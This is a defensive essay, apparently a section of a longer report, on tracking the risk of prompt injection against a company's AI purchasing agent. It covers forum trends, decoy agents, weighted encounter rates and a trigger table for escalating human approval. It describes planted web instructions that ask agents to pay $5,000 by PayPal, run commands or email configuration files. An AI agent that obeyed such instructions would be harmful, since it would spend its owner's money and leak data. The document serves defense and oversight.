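Interest in AI agents has already grown on criminal forums. Mentions of agents, indirect prompt injection and the protocol behind MCP servers rose 67% on 16 forums that the security company Bitsight followed from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). But that total includes mentions by criminals who use agents to carry out attacks. One agent on sale, MONST3R-AI, looks for weaknesses in other people's systems. Its seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 hosts, which Bitsight could not verify.

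A drop in advertisements for hidden-instruction tools can also mislead, because it is only weak evidence that attackers have lost interest. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that sales of purpose-built criminal AI services rose and then fell as buyers came to doubt their quality, while abuse of ordinary commercial models remained the most common route. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that criminals use AI every day, though much of their AI tooling has disappeared from public view.

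Copied templates are better evidence because somebody has planted them. Help Net Security reported in April that, besides the templates shared between domains, Forcepoint found one widely distributed instruction that seemed to be a test, possibly to find out which AI systems would obey before a more serious attack. A harmless test on many sites could therefore be an early warning, but a count of malicious instructions might leave it out.

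Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a planted instruction from Forcepoint's research that contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and full steps for paying. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani took this detail as a sign that the author meant the instruction for immediate use. That seems likely, but writing out the steps takes almost no effort, and probably few agents can spend $5,000 without approval. A rise in requests for small amounts might be more worrying, since more agents could pay them.

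Agent logs are the most useful signal for a company because they show what its own agents read. The company should test its scanner regularly. It could use a page like Saxton's, whose six hidden instructions included requests to run a command and to email configuration files to a stranger. A scanner that reads the raw page should find all six, and one that reads only the extracted text should find the four that reached the model.

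The signals could easily arrive out of order. For instance, agents might encounter instructions from a new version of a phishing kit before any researcher had noticed it. The company should therefore be able to act on any one signal without waiting for the others.

### Agents that browse in order to be attacked

A company can also send out decoy agents, which browse like real ones but carry nothing valuable. A decoy might have fake passwords that raise an alarm when anyone tries to use them, and a payment card with a tiny balance. If a site takes money from the card, the company learns that the attack works and where the money goes, much as the spam researchers did with their test purchases.

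A decoy would run the same searches as a company's real agents and find hostile sites by itself. Zscaler's experiment with 26 models came close to this, but its researchers sent their agent to a site they already knew was hostile. At 0.13 malicious pages per million, a decoy would have to read about 60 million typical pages to find eight malicious ones, so the company would do better to have it concentrate on riskier pages.

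The results then need weighting. Suppose decoys find 20 malicious pages per million among links from strangers' emails and 0.1 per million among search results. If the real agent gets 5% of its pages from such links and the rest from searches, its expected rate is:

*0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 per million*

A simple average of the two rates would be about 10 per million and would wrongly suggest that the company had no margin left.

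Decoys can miss attacks if attackers learn to recognise them. A hostile site could ignore decoys that keep coming back from one address, as the fake ad network from 2011 did. Decoys should therefore change addresses and use the same software as the real agents.

### A trigger table for the purchasing agent

The company should decide what it will do about each signal before the signal appears. By the time an alarm sounds, the agent may be saving so much money that managers will look for reasons to ignore it. This table uses invented thresholds for the purchasing agent and assumes that it normally meets two affected hosts a month:

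| Trigger | Action | Deadline | When the action ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular phishing kit adds instructions for shopping agents by default | Cut the spending limit from $1,000 to $100 | One week | Three months without a rise in the agent's own logs |
| Planted instructions of any kind on six or more hosts in a month | Staff inspect the pages and block malicious hosts. If it happens again the next month, cut the limit to $100 | Two days | Two months below six hosts |
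| Five malicious pages in a month | A person approves every purchase | Same day | Two months below five, and a new estimate of the margin |
| An alarm sounds again before staff have finished investigating it | A person approves every purchase | Same day | Staff finish both investigations |
| Logging stops, or the scanner misses more than one in ten test pages | A person approves every purchase | Same day | The scanner passes a new test |
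| One confirmed fraudulent purchase | Suspend the agent's card | One hour | Staff find the cause and reviewers approve a revised safety case |
| The company plans to change the model, tools or spending limit, or to double the agent's reading | Recalculate the margin and the expiry date | Before the change | Reviewers approve the new figures |
| Twelve months since approval | A person approves every purchase | Automatic | Reviewers approve a new safety case |

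Cutting the limit to $100 reduces the average cost of a malicious page from $10 to $1, so the company can tolerate 100 such pages a month instead of ten. At a growth rate of 3.04 times a year, that adds 2.1 years to the margin. It also gives staff time to find out whether the new phishing kit matters.

The threshold of five malicious pages a month is half the tolerable rate. If encounters are independent, the count will reach five in 0.4% of months when the true rate is one a month, and in 97% when it is ten. In the earlier example of a jump, the rate takes about five weeks to rise from five a month to ten, so a company that waits for a monthly total may respond too late. It should keep a running count and act as soon as the count reaches five.

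The twelve-month expiry date is a compromise. If total encounters grow by a factor of 5.8 a year, the margin lasts 1.3 years, so the expiry date comes before the margin runs out. If they grow tenfold a year, the margin runs out at twelve months, and the company would depend on the other triggers to act in time.

The trigger for repeated alarms comes from Ratiu and colleagues, who suggest extra indicators that check whether the original ones are working. Another of their checks looks for losses that occur without earlier warning. If the purchasing agent pays a scammer and none of the leading signals had moved, the company has to work out which signal it was missing before it gives the agent its card back, even if it has caught the scammer.
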